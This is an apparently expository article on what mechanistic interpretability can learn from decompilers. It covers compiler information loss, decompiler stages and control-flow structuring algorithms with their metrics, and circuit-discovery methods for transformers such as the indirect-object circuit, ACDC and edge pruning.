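# What mechanistic interpretability can learn from decompilers

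## Compiled programs, trained networks and the comparison between them

A decompiler translates a compiled program back into something close to source code. Companies used decompilers in the 1960s to move programs to new machines, and security analysts use them to read malware and to look for flaws in software whose source they do not have. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim. Its researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out. The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose.

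Mechanistic interpretability researchers often explain their work by comparing it to decompilation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared reverse engineering language models to turning complicated binaries into readable source code. A binary is a compiled program, made up of machine instructions and data, usually without names, types or comments. The comparison may be only a teaching aid, but it could also be a source of methods, since the builders of decompilers have spent more than sixty years recovering meaning from low-level code. Working out which parts of the comparison interpretability researchers can use in practice takes some knowledge of both fields.

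### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write in languages such as C, and a compiler translates the result into instructions for a particular processor. Hu and Hsia (2025), in *x86-64 Programming III*, a set of university lecture slides, work through a function that returns the larger of two integers. With a comment added and the local variable renamed, it looks like this:

```c
/* keep the better of two scores */
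long max(long x, long y) {
    long best;
    if (x > y)
        best = x;
    else
        best = y;
    return best;
}
```

For an x86-64 processor, the kind in most PCs, this compiles to five instructions. They work on registers, the processor's small fixed storage slots. By convention, the caller puts the first argument in `%rdi` and the second in `%rsi`, and the function puts its result in `%rax`.

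| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `movq %rdi, %rax` | Copy the first argument into the answer slot |
| `cmpq %rsi, %rdi` | Subtract the second argument from the first and keep only the flags |
| `jg done` | If the first was greater, skip the next instruction |
| `movq %rsi, %rax` | Overwrite the answer with the second argument |
| `done: ret` | Return to the caller |

The flags are single bits that record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero or negative. The jump happens when the zero flag is off and the sign flag equals the overflow flag, which means "greater than" for signed numbers.

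Compilation has removed the comment and the names `x`, `y` and `best`. The labels `max` and `done` appear only in the printed listing, because the finished program refers to places in the code by address. The nesting has gone too. The two assignments in the arms of the `if` statement have become a default assignment, a conditional jump, and a second assignment that corrects the first if the jump isn't taken.

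Some information about types survives compilation. The suffix `q` marks 64-bit values, and `jg` is the jump for signed numbers. If the programmer had declared the arguments unsigned, the compiler would have picked `ja`. But nothing in the five instructions shows that the numbers are scores.

Function boundaries become hard to find in larger programs. The linker may place another function or data after `ret`, and the machine stores both in the same form. Compilers also copy small functions into the places that call them, which removes the boundary, and they add routines of their own. Cifuentes and Gough (1995), in *Decompilation of Binary Programs*, counted 23 procedures in a compiled C program that only prints "hello world", of which the programmer had written one.

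Because compilation discards so much information, different source programs can compile to the same binary. The chapter *if Statements in Assembly* in the online textbook *Dive into Systems* has two versions of a function that adds one to a number in memory. One uses `if` and the other uses C's `?:` shorthand, but the compiler produces identical instructions for both, so no decompiler could determine which one the programmer wrote. Equivalent source programs can also compile to different instructions. The textbook's function for the smaller of two integers compiles to jumps when written with `if`, and to a conditional move with no jumps when written with the shorthand. Since the original text can't be reliably recovered, a decompiler should aim instead for code that behaves as the binary does and that a person can follow.

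### How a decompiler works back to C

*The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a review of 66 studies, lists the stages of a traditional decompiler in order: disassembly, lifting, control-flow graph recovery, data-flow analysis, type recovery, structuring and code generation. The `max` function is large enough to show each stage.

Disassembly turns bytes into instructions. Cifuentes and Gough's decompiler, `dcc`, starts at the program's entry point and reads forward until it meets a jump, a call or a return, then continues from every place the program could go next. This works well unless the program computes a jump's destination while running, as a `switch` statement does when it looks up its target in a table. In those cases, `dcc` looks for instruction sequences that compilers are known to produce.

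Lifting translates the instructions one by one into an intermediate representation (IR), a uniform language for the later analysis. Ghidra, a free and widely used decompiler, uses a formal description of each processor to turn every machine instruction into operations of an IR called p-code, according to its developers' documentation, *Decompiler Analysis Engine*. Most of the later stages then don't depend on which processor the program was for. The IR is longer than the machine code because an instruction's side effects, such as the flags that `cmpq` sets, need separate operations.

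The control-flow graph comes next. Its nodes are straight runs of instructions with one way in and one way out, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. The graph for `max` has three nodes: the copy, comparison and jump; the overwriting copy; and the return. The first node leads to both of the others, and the second leads to the third, so the graph is a triangle.

Much of decompilation is data-flow analysis. For every place that uses a value, the decompiler finds the instructions that could have produced it. In `max`, only the comparison sets the flags that the jump uses, so the decompiler combines the two into a single conditional jump on "first argument greater than second" and removes the flags. It removes temporary registers in much the same way. Cifuentes and Gough give an example in which `dcc` turns seven instructions that copy, extend and divide numbers into one assignment,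 `si = di % 10`.

Ghidra does this analysis in static single assignment form, in which each variable receives its value at exactly one place. The answer slot in `max` therefore becomes three variables:

$$a_1 = x, \qquad a_2 = y, \qquad a_3 = \varphi(a_1, a_2)$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for whichever value was assigned on the path the program took. Ghidra later has to merge such fragments of variables into the variables a reader would expect, and it must never merge two that hold different values at the same time.

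Type recovery infers what kind of value each variable holds. An instruction for floating-point arithmetic is good evidence, and so is a call to a library function whose argument types are public. The decompiler then passes each conclusion along to related variables. Structuring turns the graph into nested statements. The triangle becomes an `if` with no `else`, though graphs from real programs are often tangled enough that researchers keep publishing new algorithms for the job. Code generation prints the result and makes up the missing names. In the naming style of `dcc`, the output for `max` would be something like this:

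```c
long proc_1(long arg0, long arg1) {
    long loc1;
    loc1 = arg0;
    if (arg0 <= arg1)
        loc1 = arg1;
    return loc1;
}
```

Working decompilers don't strictly follow the listed order of stages. angr, an open-source analysis platform, recovers the control-flow graph before it lifts anything, and it looks for variables only after several rounds of simplification. Ghidra repeats its central stages because it often cannot determine which memory locations a function uses until it has simplified the registers, and finding a new location allows further simplification.

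Cifuentes and Gough ran `dcc` on a small program that computes Fibonacci numbers and printed the output next to the original source. The decompiler turned 85 low-level instructions into 16 high-level ones, and the new program did the same thing as the original. However, a `for` loop had become a `while` loop, and the function `fib` had become `proc_1`, with two local variables that the programmer never declared. The function's result, an unsigned integer in the source, came back as a signed one because no instruction in the function used it as unsigned. The signed type fitted all the evidence in that function but was wrong, which is a typical error in decompilation.

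### From Halstead to neural decompilers

According to *History of Decompilation (1960-1979)*, a page on the Program Transformation wiki, Joel Donnelly wrote the first decompiler in 1960 at a US Navy electronics laboratory, under the supervision of Maurice Halstead. Its successors helped firms move programs to a new generation of computers. Halstead found that halving the share of instructions not yet decompiled correctly would take about as much effort as the whole project had taken so far, because the easy cases came first.

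Cristina Cifuentes's 1994 doctoral thesis gave decompilers their modern layout, with one part for the source machine, one for the target language and a general-purpose part in between. Hex-Rays released version 1.0 of its commercial decompiler in September 2007, according to *IDA*, the company's product history. The US National Security Agency released Ghidra to the public for free (NSA, 2019).

Katz, Ruchti and Schulte (2018) started a different line of work in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Decompilation* by training a neural network to translate short stretches of machine code into C, much as one would translate between human languages. Neural decompilers write more natural code than traditional ones, but they make mistakes that traditional ones do not. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) compares several decompiled versions of a function that splits a number into two factors.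 Ghidra's version is correct but hard to read, with a `goto` and the function name `FUN_00101140`. An earlier neural decompiler produced a tidy loop but left out the condition that should end it.

Their system, Decaf, has a language model write many candidates from Ghidra's output, compiles them all, and uses a second model to pick the one whose machine code best matches the original. On optimised functions with their symbols removed, 83.9% of its answers passed the tests for correct behaviour, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier neural system. For the factor-splitting function, it returned correct code but named the function `get_shape` and added an image type with rows and columns. The programmer had named the function `createDimensions` and passed it a plain array. Names from a neural decompiler are plausible guesses that can't be checked against the binary.

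### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are transformers, and most interpretability work comparable to decompilation is about them. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in pairs of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 such pairs. After the last pair, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into scores.

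Each attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Elhage and colleagues write the output of one head at position $i$ in a form equivalent to

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The numbers $A_{ij}$ add up to 1 and fix how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$; the head computes them from the vectors themselves, using two further matrices. $W_V$ selects what to take from the source, and $W_O$ determines how to write it into the stream at the destination. An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

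All of these matrices are weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular text using the weights, so they vary from text to text. They include the residual stream and the values of the neurons.

Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers, only the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The whole model is the product $W_U W_E$, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, and the best it can do is approximate how often one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack", for example). The table is easy to read because each entry connects two tokens. In a transformer with MLP layers, most connections are between neurons or directions in the residual stream, which don't come with labels.

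### Olah's table and the search for variables

In June 2022, Chris Olah laid out the comparison in a table in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The table pairs only general terms, and the `max` function and the transformer provide an example of each.

| Compiled program | In `max` | Neural network | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | The five instructions | Parameters | The weight matrices |
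| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | An x86-64 chip | Architecture | The fixed arrangement of attention and MLP layers |
| Program state, memory | The contents of registers and flags | Activations | The residual stream and neuron values for one text |
| Variable, memory location | `best`, in `%rax` | Neuron or feature direction | A direction in the residual stream |

A feature, listed in the last row, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural. Researchers often model it as a direction in activation space. Olah thinks this row matters most and calls finding the features arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

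The argument starts from the size of the input space. Nobody could understand `max` by listing its answers, since two 64-bit arguments allow $2^{128}$ combinations, more than $10^{38}$. The space of possible images or texts is far larger. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying tiny networks, and others by asking only how a network behaves near one input. Olah once had high hopes for the idea that real inputs fill only a small part of the space, but gave it up because even a single photograph has too many realistic variations, since any object could enter the frame from any side.

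A programmer who reverse engineers a binary faces the same explosion and avoids it by reading the code, whose length does not grow with the number of possible inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one. But a parameter describes how one activation affects a later one, so it cannot be understood until both activations are. Olah's example is the statement `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` are. Activations are themselves vectors with thousands of dimensions, so understanding them runs into the same explosion. Reverse engineers solve this problem for computer memory by dividing it into variables that they can understand one at a time, and Olah concludes that interpretability has to do the same with activations.

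Olah considers variables more important than modularity, the division of a network into parts with separate jobs, though others would rank modularity first. He argues that modularity makes a program easier to understand, but that without variables it can't be understood at all. A program written as one giant function is unpleasant to read, but one whose memory does not divide into coherent variables is much worse.

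Olah calls the essay informal, and it rests on analogy and experience with vision models rather than new experiments. Still, a comparison with the decompiler's stages supports its emphasis on variables. Much of what a decompiler does before it reaches the variables is hardly needed for a transformer, because instructions don't have to be separated from data, each weight's place in the computation is known, and the layers run in the same order on every text. The remaining work is largely finding variables, and a network's structure helps less with this than a processor's does. In `max`, the hardware keeps `%rdi` separate from `%rax`. The residual stream has no such slots. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no special reason to treat the stream's individual coordinates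 as the variables.

Neurons look more promising. Processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to keep related information together in bytes. Olah suggests that the nonlinear function in a neural network, which acts on each neuron separately, similarly encourages features to line up with neurons. Sometimes they do, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks store more features than they have dimensions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with attention heads and conclude that networks do not naturally split into their architectural components. They divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation, and decomposition has to come first.

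Even so, "central" may be slightly too strong. Olah grants that variables get their meaning from the operations that use them, so neither can be fully worked out before the other. Decompilers such as Ghidra handle this by making several passes, improving their account of the variables and the operations together. An interpretability researcher who waits for a finished list of features before studying how the network uses them would be attempting something that no decompiler attempts.

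A row of Olah's table is useful in practice if a technique built for one side also works on the other. Type recovery works on binaries because processors handle pointers differently from floating-point numbers, so it could work on networks only if they also treat different kinds of features in visibly different ways. An engineer can check a decompiler's output by compiling it and running it against the original program. The same check would help with a network only if someone first produced an explanation complete enough to run.

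## Recovering control structure from a binary

The control-flow graph of `max` had only three nodes, so turning it into an `if` statement was easy. Many real programs contain functions with a hundred nodes or more, and no algorithm structures all of them well. A transformer has no jumps to structure, so these algorithms don't apply to it directly, but their history is useful to interpretability researchers. For about ten years, decompiler researchers judged structuring largely by counting the `goto` statements in the output, and the count turned out to be a poor guide. One group then made progress by studying the compiler that had produced the binaries.

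### Regions, patterns and gotos

A structuring algorithm searches the graph for regions that correspond to C statements. Each region must be single-entry, single-exit, which means that control enters at one node and leaves towards one place. C's `if`, `while` and `switch` statements all produce such regions unless the programmer uses `goto`, which jumps to a labelled line elsewhere in the function.

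Suppose a function tests whether a file is open. If it is, the function reads lines until none are left, and in either case it then returns. The graph has four nodes: the file test, the end-of-file test, the block that reads a line, and the return. A pattern-matching algorithm works from the inside out:

1. The end-of-file test leads to the reading block, which leads back to the test. This is the pattern of a `while` loop, so the algorithm replaces the two nodes with a single node that stands for the loop.
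2. The file test now leads either to the loop or past it. This is the triangle of an `if` with no `else`, and the algorithm merges these nodes too.
3. The two remaining nodes run one after the other, so they form a sequence.

The order of the merges gives the nesting: a `while` inside an `if`, followed by a `return`.

The method gets stuck when no region matches a known pattern. *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (Basque, Bajaj et al., 2024) gives three reasons. The programmer may have written a `goto`, the decompiler may lack a pattern that the compiler uses, or an optimisation may have rearranged the graph. Decompilers usually respond by removing an edge from the graph and writing it in the output as a `goto`, so that the rest of the graph may match a pattern. The output still does what the binary does, but the reader has to follow a jump.

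An algorithm could turn every edge into a goto without ever failing, but its output would be hardly easier to read than machine code. *SoK* (2025), a survey of structuring methods by Behner, Enders and Padilla, describes three other ways to handle a region that doesn't fit a standard control structure. The decompiler can copy code so that two paths no longer share it. It can test a condition again later, which is safe only if the condition's value hasn't changed in the meantime. Or it can add a variable that records which path the program took. All three make the output longer or more complicated, and structuring algorithms differ largely in which of them they allow.

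### From intervals to combing

Cifuentes's `dcc` divided the control-flow graph into intervals, which are the largest regions that control can enter at only one node. As Abusabha and Hwang describe the method, it collapses the loops and conditionals it recognises, then repeats the division on the smaller graph. It uses rules of thumb to handle irregular exits, and does less well on graphs with loops that have more than one entry point.

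Phoenix followed in 2013. *Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*, by its designers Brumley, Lee and colleagues, reports that Phoenix recovered 30 times more structure than earlier published algorithms. Phoenix merges every region that matches a pattern and removes an edge only when it can make no more progress. It then resumes matching, and repeats this process, called iterative refinement, until the whole graph is a single node.

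One node dominates another if every path from the start of the function to the second node passes through the first. Phoenix prefers to remove edges between two nodes when neither dominates the other. These edges tend to cut across the nesting, so removing them disrupts it least.

Phoenix still produced gotos, and so did Hex-Rays. In Hex-Rays output for a sample of the Zeus malware, Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues, in *No More Gotos*, counted 1,571 of them in 49,514 lines, or about one every 32 lines. Their decompiler, DREAM (2015), produces none. It doesn't use fixed patterns. For a region without loops, it works out the condition under which the program gets from the region's entry $h$ to each node $n$:

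$$c_r(h,n) = \bigvee_{v \in \mathrm{Preds}(n)} \big( c_r(h,v) \wedge \tau(v,n) \big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Preds}(n)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to $n$, and $\tau(v,n)$ is the condition for taking the edge from $v$. The formula means that the program reaches $n$ if it reaches one of $n$'s predecessors and then takes the edge to $n$. DREAM lists the blocks in an order that respects the edges and puts each one inside an `if` with its own condition. It then simplifies the result, for example by turning two blocks with opposite conditions into the arms of an `if`-`else`.

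DREAM first writes a loop as an endless loop in which every exit is a `break`. Rewriting rules then turn it into a `while` loop if it starts with a conditional `break`, or a `do`-`while` loop if it ends with one. If the exits lead to different places, DREAM adds a variable to record which exit the program took.

*A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (Gussoni, Di Federico and colleagues, 2020) also avoids gotos, mainly by copying code. Its algorithm, built on the rev.ng analysis framework, examines the nodes between each test and the point where the test's branches rejoin. The test must dominate all of these nodes, so if a path reaches one of them without passing through the test, the algorithm gives that path its own copy of the node. After this "combing", the graph consists of clean diamonds that translate easily into `if` statements.

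The slides for *A Comb for Decompiled C Code* report results on GNU Coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools. At the common optimisation level O2, the Hex-Rays decompiler in IDA produced 2,082 gotos and Ghidra 2,062, while rev.ng produced none. rev.ng's combing made the functions 15% larger. It increased cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, by 36%, compared with 60% for IDA and 72% for Ghidra. By the usual measures of the time, combing clearly succeeded.

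### A scheduler function in three decompilers

Basque and colleagues question these measures with a function based on the Linux kernel's job scheduler. With shorter names, the source is:

```c
int schedule(int next, int fast, int mode) {
    if (next && fast) {
        complete();
        if (mode == EARLY)
            goto cleanup;
        start_next();
    }
    refresh();
    if (fast)
        unlock();
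cleanup:
    complete();
    log_all();
    return status(fast);
}
```

The programmer used `goto` deliberately here, to skip to the clean-up code. The compiler, GCC, then applies an optimisation called jump threading. If the program has reached `start_next()`, `fast` must be true, so there's no need to test it again after `refresh()`. GCC puts a second copy of `refresh()` straight after `start_next()` and jumps from there to `unlock()`. This saves an instruction or two, but the binary now contains an extra call and a path that runs from inside one `if` statement into the middle of another.

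Phoenix follows the binary closely. With the variable names put back, the part of its output before the clean-up code is:

```c
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode == EARLY)
        goto L2;
    start_next();
    refresh();
    goto L1;
}
refresh();
if (!fast)
    goto L2;
L1:
unlock();
L2:
```

The programmer wrote one of the three gotos. Jump threading produced `goto L1` and duplicated the call to `refresh()`. The `goto L2` after `if (!fast)` appears only because Phoenix lacks a pattern for this kind of `if` statement.

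DREAM's output has no gotos:

```c
if (next && fast) {
    complete();
    if (mode != EARLY) {
        start_next();
        refresh();
    }
}
if (!next || !fast)
    refresh();
if (fast && (!next || mode != EARLY))
    unlock();
```

The last condition comes from the formula for reaching conditions. In the binary, the program can get to `unlock()` in two ways, through either copy of `refresh()`. Writing $n$ for `next`, $f$ for `fast` and $e$ for `mode == EARLY`, the condition is

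$$(n \wedge f \wedge \neg e) \vee (\neg(n \wedge f) \wedge f) = f \wedge (\neg n \vee \neg e)$$

This is correct, but the programmer wrote only `if (fast)`. A reader of DREAM's version has to check three variables against the conditions above to find out when `unlock()` runs. The duplicated call also remains.

Basque and colleagues' algorithm, SAILR, finds the two identical calls to `refresh()` and a `goto` connected to one of them, which it treats as a sign of jump threading. After merging the calls, it has to preserve where each path goes next. The path from `start_next()` should go to `unlock()`, and the other path should go there only if `fast` is true. Since `fast` is always true on the path from `start_next()`, a single `if (fast)` works for both. The result has the same structure as the source, including the programmer's `goto`.

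DREAM's output has no gotos, so counting gotos alone ranks it above SAILR's output, which has one, and above the source itself. Basque and colleagues therefore compare the control-flow graphs of the output and the source using graph edit distance, the smallest number of nodes and edges that must be added or removed to turn one graph into the other. The distance is 0 for SAILR, 2 for Phoenix and 21 for DREAM.

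Phoenix's score comes from one incorrect edge. In the source, the block with `start_next()` leads to the block that calls `refresh()` and tests `fast`, but in Phoenix's output it leads to `unlock()`. Correcting this requires deleting one edge and adding another. The needless `goto L2` does not add to the score because `if (!fast) goto L2` and `if (fast) unlock()` have the same graph. Graph edit distance therefore measures changes to control flow, but not whether gotos express the same flow more clumsily.

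### Tracing gotos back to the compiler

Before designing SAILR, Basque and colleagues looked for the origin of each of the 3,002 `goto`s in the Hex-Rays output for 1,150 Coreutils functions. GCC can save a copy of the program after each internal step, so they searched these copies for the step that made a `goto` necessary. They then switched that step off, recompiled, and checked that the `goto` disappeared.

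Nine causes accounted for all the gotos. Three are optimisations that duplicate code, such as jump threading. Another three merge duplicate code. For example, when a function has several `return -1` statements, cross jumping keeps one and replaces the others with jumps to it. The remaining causes involve `switch` statements, built-in functions such as string comparison, and functions that never return. About 17% of the gotos came from transformations that GCC performs even with optimisation turned off.

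SAILR undoes many of these compiler optimisations. It merges code that the compiler duplicated and duplicates code that the compiler merged. It must do these in the right order, or it could copy blocks again that it had just combined. It searches only near gotos and restructures the function after making changes, since undoing one optimisation can expose another.

Some of the improvement came from using more information about the program's environment. The C library function `error` returns if its first argument is zero and otherwise ends the program. GCC therefore leaves out the path after a call that can't return. A decompiler without this information adds the path back, and the graph may then no longer fit any pattern. SAILR's decompiler checks the argument at each call.

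Basque and colleagues' findings from GCC 9.5 also helped with other compilers. On 433 Coreutils functions compiled with Clang 14, SAILR produced 167 gotos and Hex-Rays 454. For GCC 5, the numbers were 152 and 464. The gain almost vanished with Microsoft's compiler (12 gotos against 14), though that test covered only 45 functions from one library. The approach relies on the compiler working in separate steps that researchers can inspect and switch off. It is much less clear that neural network training has steps that anyone could reverse in this way.

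### Fewer gotos and closer code

For their main evaluation, Basque and colleagues used GCC 9.5 at optimization level O2 to compile 7,355 functions from 26 popular Debian Linux packages. The source code contained 1,367 gotos, all intentional.

| | Gotos | Boolean operators | Function calls | Mean graph edit distance (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 |
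| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng's combing | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 |

DREAM and combing, the two methods that produce no gotos, are the furthest from the source overall. Both add complexity elsewhere. DREAM's output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source because it replaces jumps with conditions, and combing triples the number of calls by copying code. Most of the distance comes from a minority of functions. The median distance is 10 for DREAM and 8 for both combing and SAILR.

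These results may be somewhat unfair to DREAM, Phoenix and combing, because Basque and colleagues had to write their own versions of all three algorithms. The original decompilers were unavailable, wouldn't build or kept crashing. Still, the pattern matches what the algorithms are designed to do. Yakdan and colleagues considered DREAM successful in that it produced no gotos and was more compact than Hex-Rays on 72.7% of functions. Both measures can improve while the code becomes less like what a programmer would write. Interpretability researchers run a similar risk if they score explanations of a network by one easily counted property, such as length.

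SAILR's advantage is narrower than the paper's argument might suggest. Compared with the source, Hex-Rays produced 4,748 excess gotos and SAILR produced 1,306. But Hex-Rays was slightly closer to the source in graph edit distance, and Phoenix tied with SAILR on that measure despite having three times as many gotos. In a separate test on 953 Coreutils functions, adding missing patterns and then reversing optimisations reduced the gotos from 1,761 to 1,410 and then to 666, but the total graph edit distance stayed within 1% of its starting value.

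Part of the explanation may be that the distance ignores many gotos, as it did in the scheduler example. The estimates are also rough. Computing the exact distance is usually too slow for graphs with more than 12 nodes, so Basque and colleagues split the graphs into regions, compare the regions separately and add up the results. For one graph with over 200 nodes, the exact distance was 4 and the estimate was 306.

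A goto count close to the source's can also mislead. On a set of functions compiled without optimisation, the source had 1,000 gotos and SAILR's output had 426. SAILR must therefore have removed at least 574 gotos that the programmers wrote on purpose. Basque and colleagues criticise goto-free decompilers for the same fault.

### Readers, order and time

Closeness to the source is itself a proxy for what an analyst needs. To support graph edit distance as a measure, Basque and colleagues used data from 30 people who had tried to rewrite a binary as C by hand. The distance fell as their attempts compiled to something closer to the binary. This shows that the distance tracks similarity to the source, but not that similar code is easier to understand. Behner and colleagues object to using the source as the standard because malware authors may not have written good code, and may have scrambled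 it before compiling.

Decompiler users don't always prefer output that stays close to the machine code. Enders, Behner and colleagues (2022), in *dewolf*, ran three surveys while building a goto-free decompiler based on DREAM's approach. In the last one, more than four out of five participants ranked dewolf's version of a function above its competitors' versions. Enders and colleagues concluded that decompilers should depart more boldly from the machine code's structure when it helps the reader. The survey covered few functions and tested the team's own tool, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that goto-free code can be very readable when the conditions stay simple.

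Behner and colleagues divide structuring into four problems: deciding which regions correspond directly to C statements, handling the regions that don't, choosing the order in which to translate regions, and finishing in a reasonable time. Solving one can make another worse. In their example, a function consists mainly of a `switch` statement, which the compiler has split into a jump table and some separate comparisons. dewolf recovers the whole `switch`. SAILR copies the default case to avoid a `goto`, which makes sense locally, but the copy leaves one of the cases outside the `switch`.

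Trying every combination of choices and keeping the best result would avoid such mistakes, but it would take far too long. For a function with 100 nodes, Behner and colleagues consider a decision tree with $2^{100}$ outcomes, which would take about $10^{15}$ days to check at a tenth of a nanosecond each. Some 70% of the samples in Malpedia, a malware collection, have at least one function of that size.

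Even current algorithms can be too slow. Given five minutes for each of 1,000 malware functions, Ghidra timed out on 1.2% and Hex-Rays on 2.1%. DREAM and SAILR timed out on 19.5% and 20.6%, though some of the difference is due to their being implemented in Python.

Behner and colleagues shrink the search. To find the best output, an algorithm needs to consider only one of the regions that start at a given node and translate directly into C. But they know of no practical way to tell for certain whether a loop-free region has a direct translation, and the regions that need a `goto` or some duplication remain too numerous to check. Future algorithms will have to choose among them by rules of thumb, and researchers still lack a reliable measure of which output is best.

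## Recovering circuits from a transformer

A transformer has far too many connections to make sense of all at once, though unlike a compiled program it has no jumps to untangle. Each attention head and MLP layer can read what all the earlier ones added to the residual stream, so the network's graph has an edge from each of these components to nearly all the later ones. Interpretability researchers therefore look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. They find it mainly by removing whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

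### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the heads responsible. It measured the behaviour by the logit difference, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over sentences built from 15 templates.

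To switch a head off, the researchers replaced its output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, a method called mean ablation. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The researchers then worked backwards from the output. At each step, they used activations from a three-name sentence to patch the direct connections from one head at a time to the parts they had already identified, and kept the heads with the largest effects.

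They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this record to the last word, "to", and steer the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

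The heads that detect the repetition mainly record the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues patched these heads with activations from sentences in which the first "John" stood somewhere else. This lowered the logit difference almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in activations from sentences with a different name at the same position had less than a tenth of that effect. Wang and colleagues compare the record to a pointer, a value in a program that gives the location of other data.

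The researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. The circuit consists of heads at particular positions in the sentence, and it contains only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. However, the researchers left every MLP layer running, so the real computation is larger than the 1.1% figure suggests.

### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the slowest part of this work into an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher supplies the graph, prompts that show the behaviour, contrasting prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$. Deleting an edge means giving the receiving component the activation that the sending component has on the contrasting prompt. The search then runs as follows:

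1. Start at the output, with every edge in place.
2. Delete one of the edges into the current component and measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's.
3. If the distance has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. When all the incoming edges have had their turn, move one component back towards the input and repeat.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions $p_G$ and the circuit's predictions $p_C$:

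$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_y p_G(y) \log \frac{p_G(y)}{p_C(y)}$$

It is zero if the circuit and the model give every token $y$ the same probability. It grows when the circuit gives a low probability to tokens that the model gives a high probability.

Conmy and colleagues tried the ACDC algorithm on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which is impractical for large models such as CodeLlama-13B, with its 3.88 million edges.

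Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once, using two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and contrasting prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. This assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as one activation replaces the other. If the loss is flat near the normal activation and steep further along, the estimate wrongly suggests that the edge doesn't matter. With KL divergence as the loss, the method fails completely, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is at its minimum and every gradient is zero.

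*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixes this by averaging the gradient over five steps between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. On six tasks, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as those from the simpler estimate. Both methods found circuits that overlapped heavily with known ones, so measuring overlap alone would have missed the difference in faithfulness.

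A third approach learns which edges to keep. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a gate $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives

$$\sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is the normal output of $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its output on the contrasting prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the gates. In simplified form, the objective is

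$$\min_z \; \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_G \,\|\, p_C) \big] + \lambda \sum_{j<i} z_{ji}$$

The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the model's, and the second penalises open gates. Bhaskar and colleagues use a somewhat more complicated penalty that steers the share of deleted edges towards a target. After training, they round every gate to 0 or 1.

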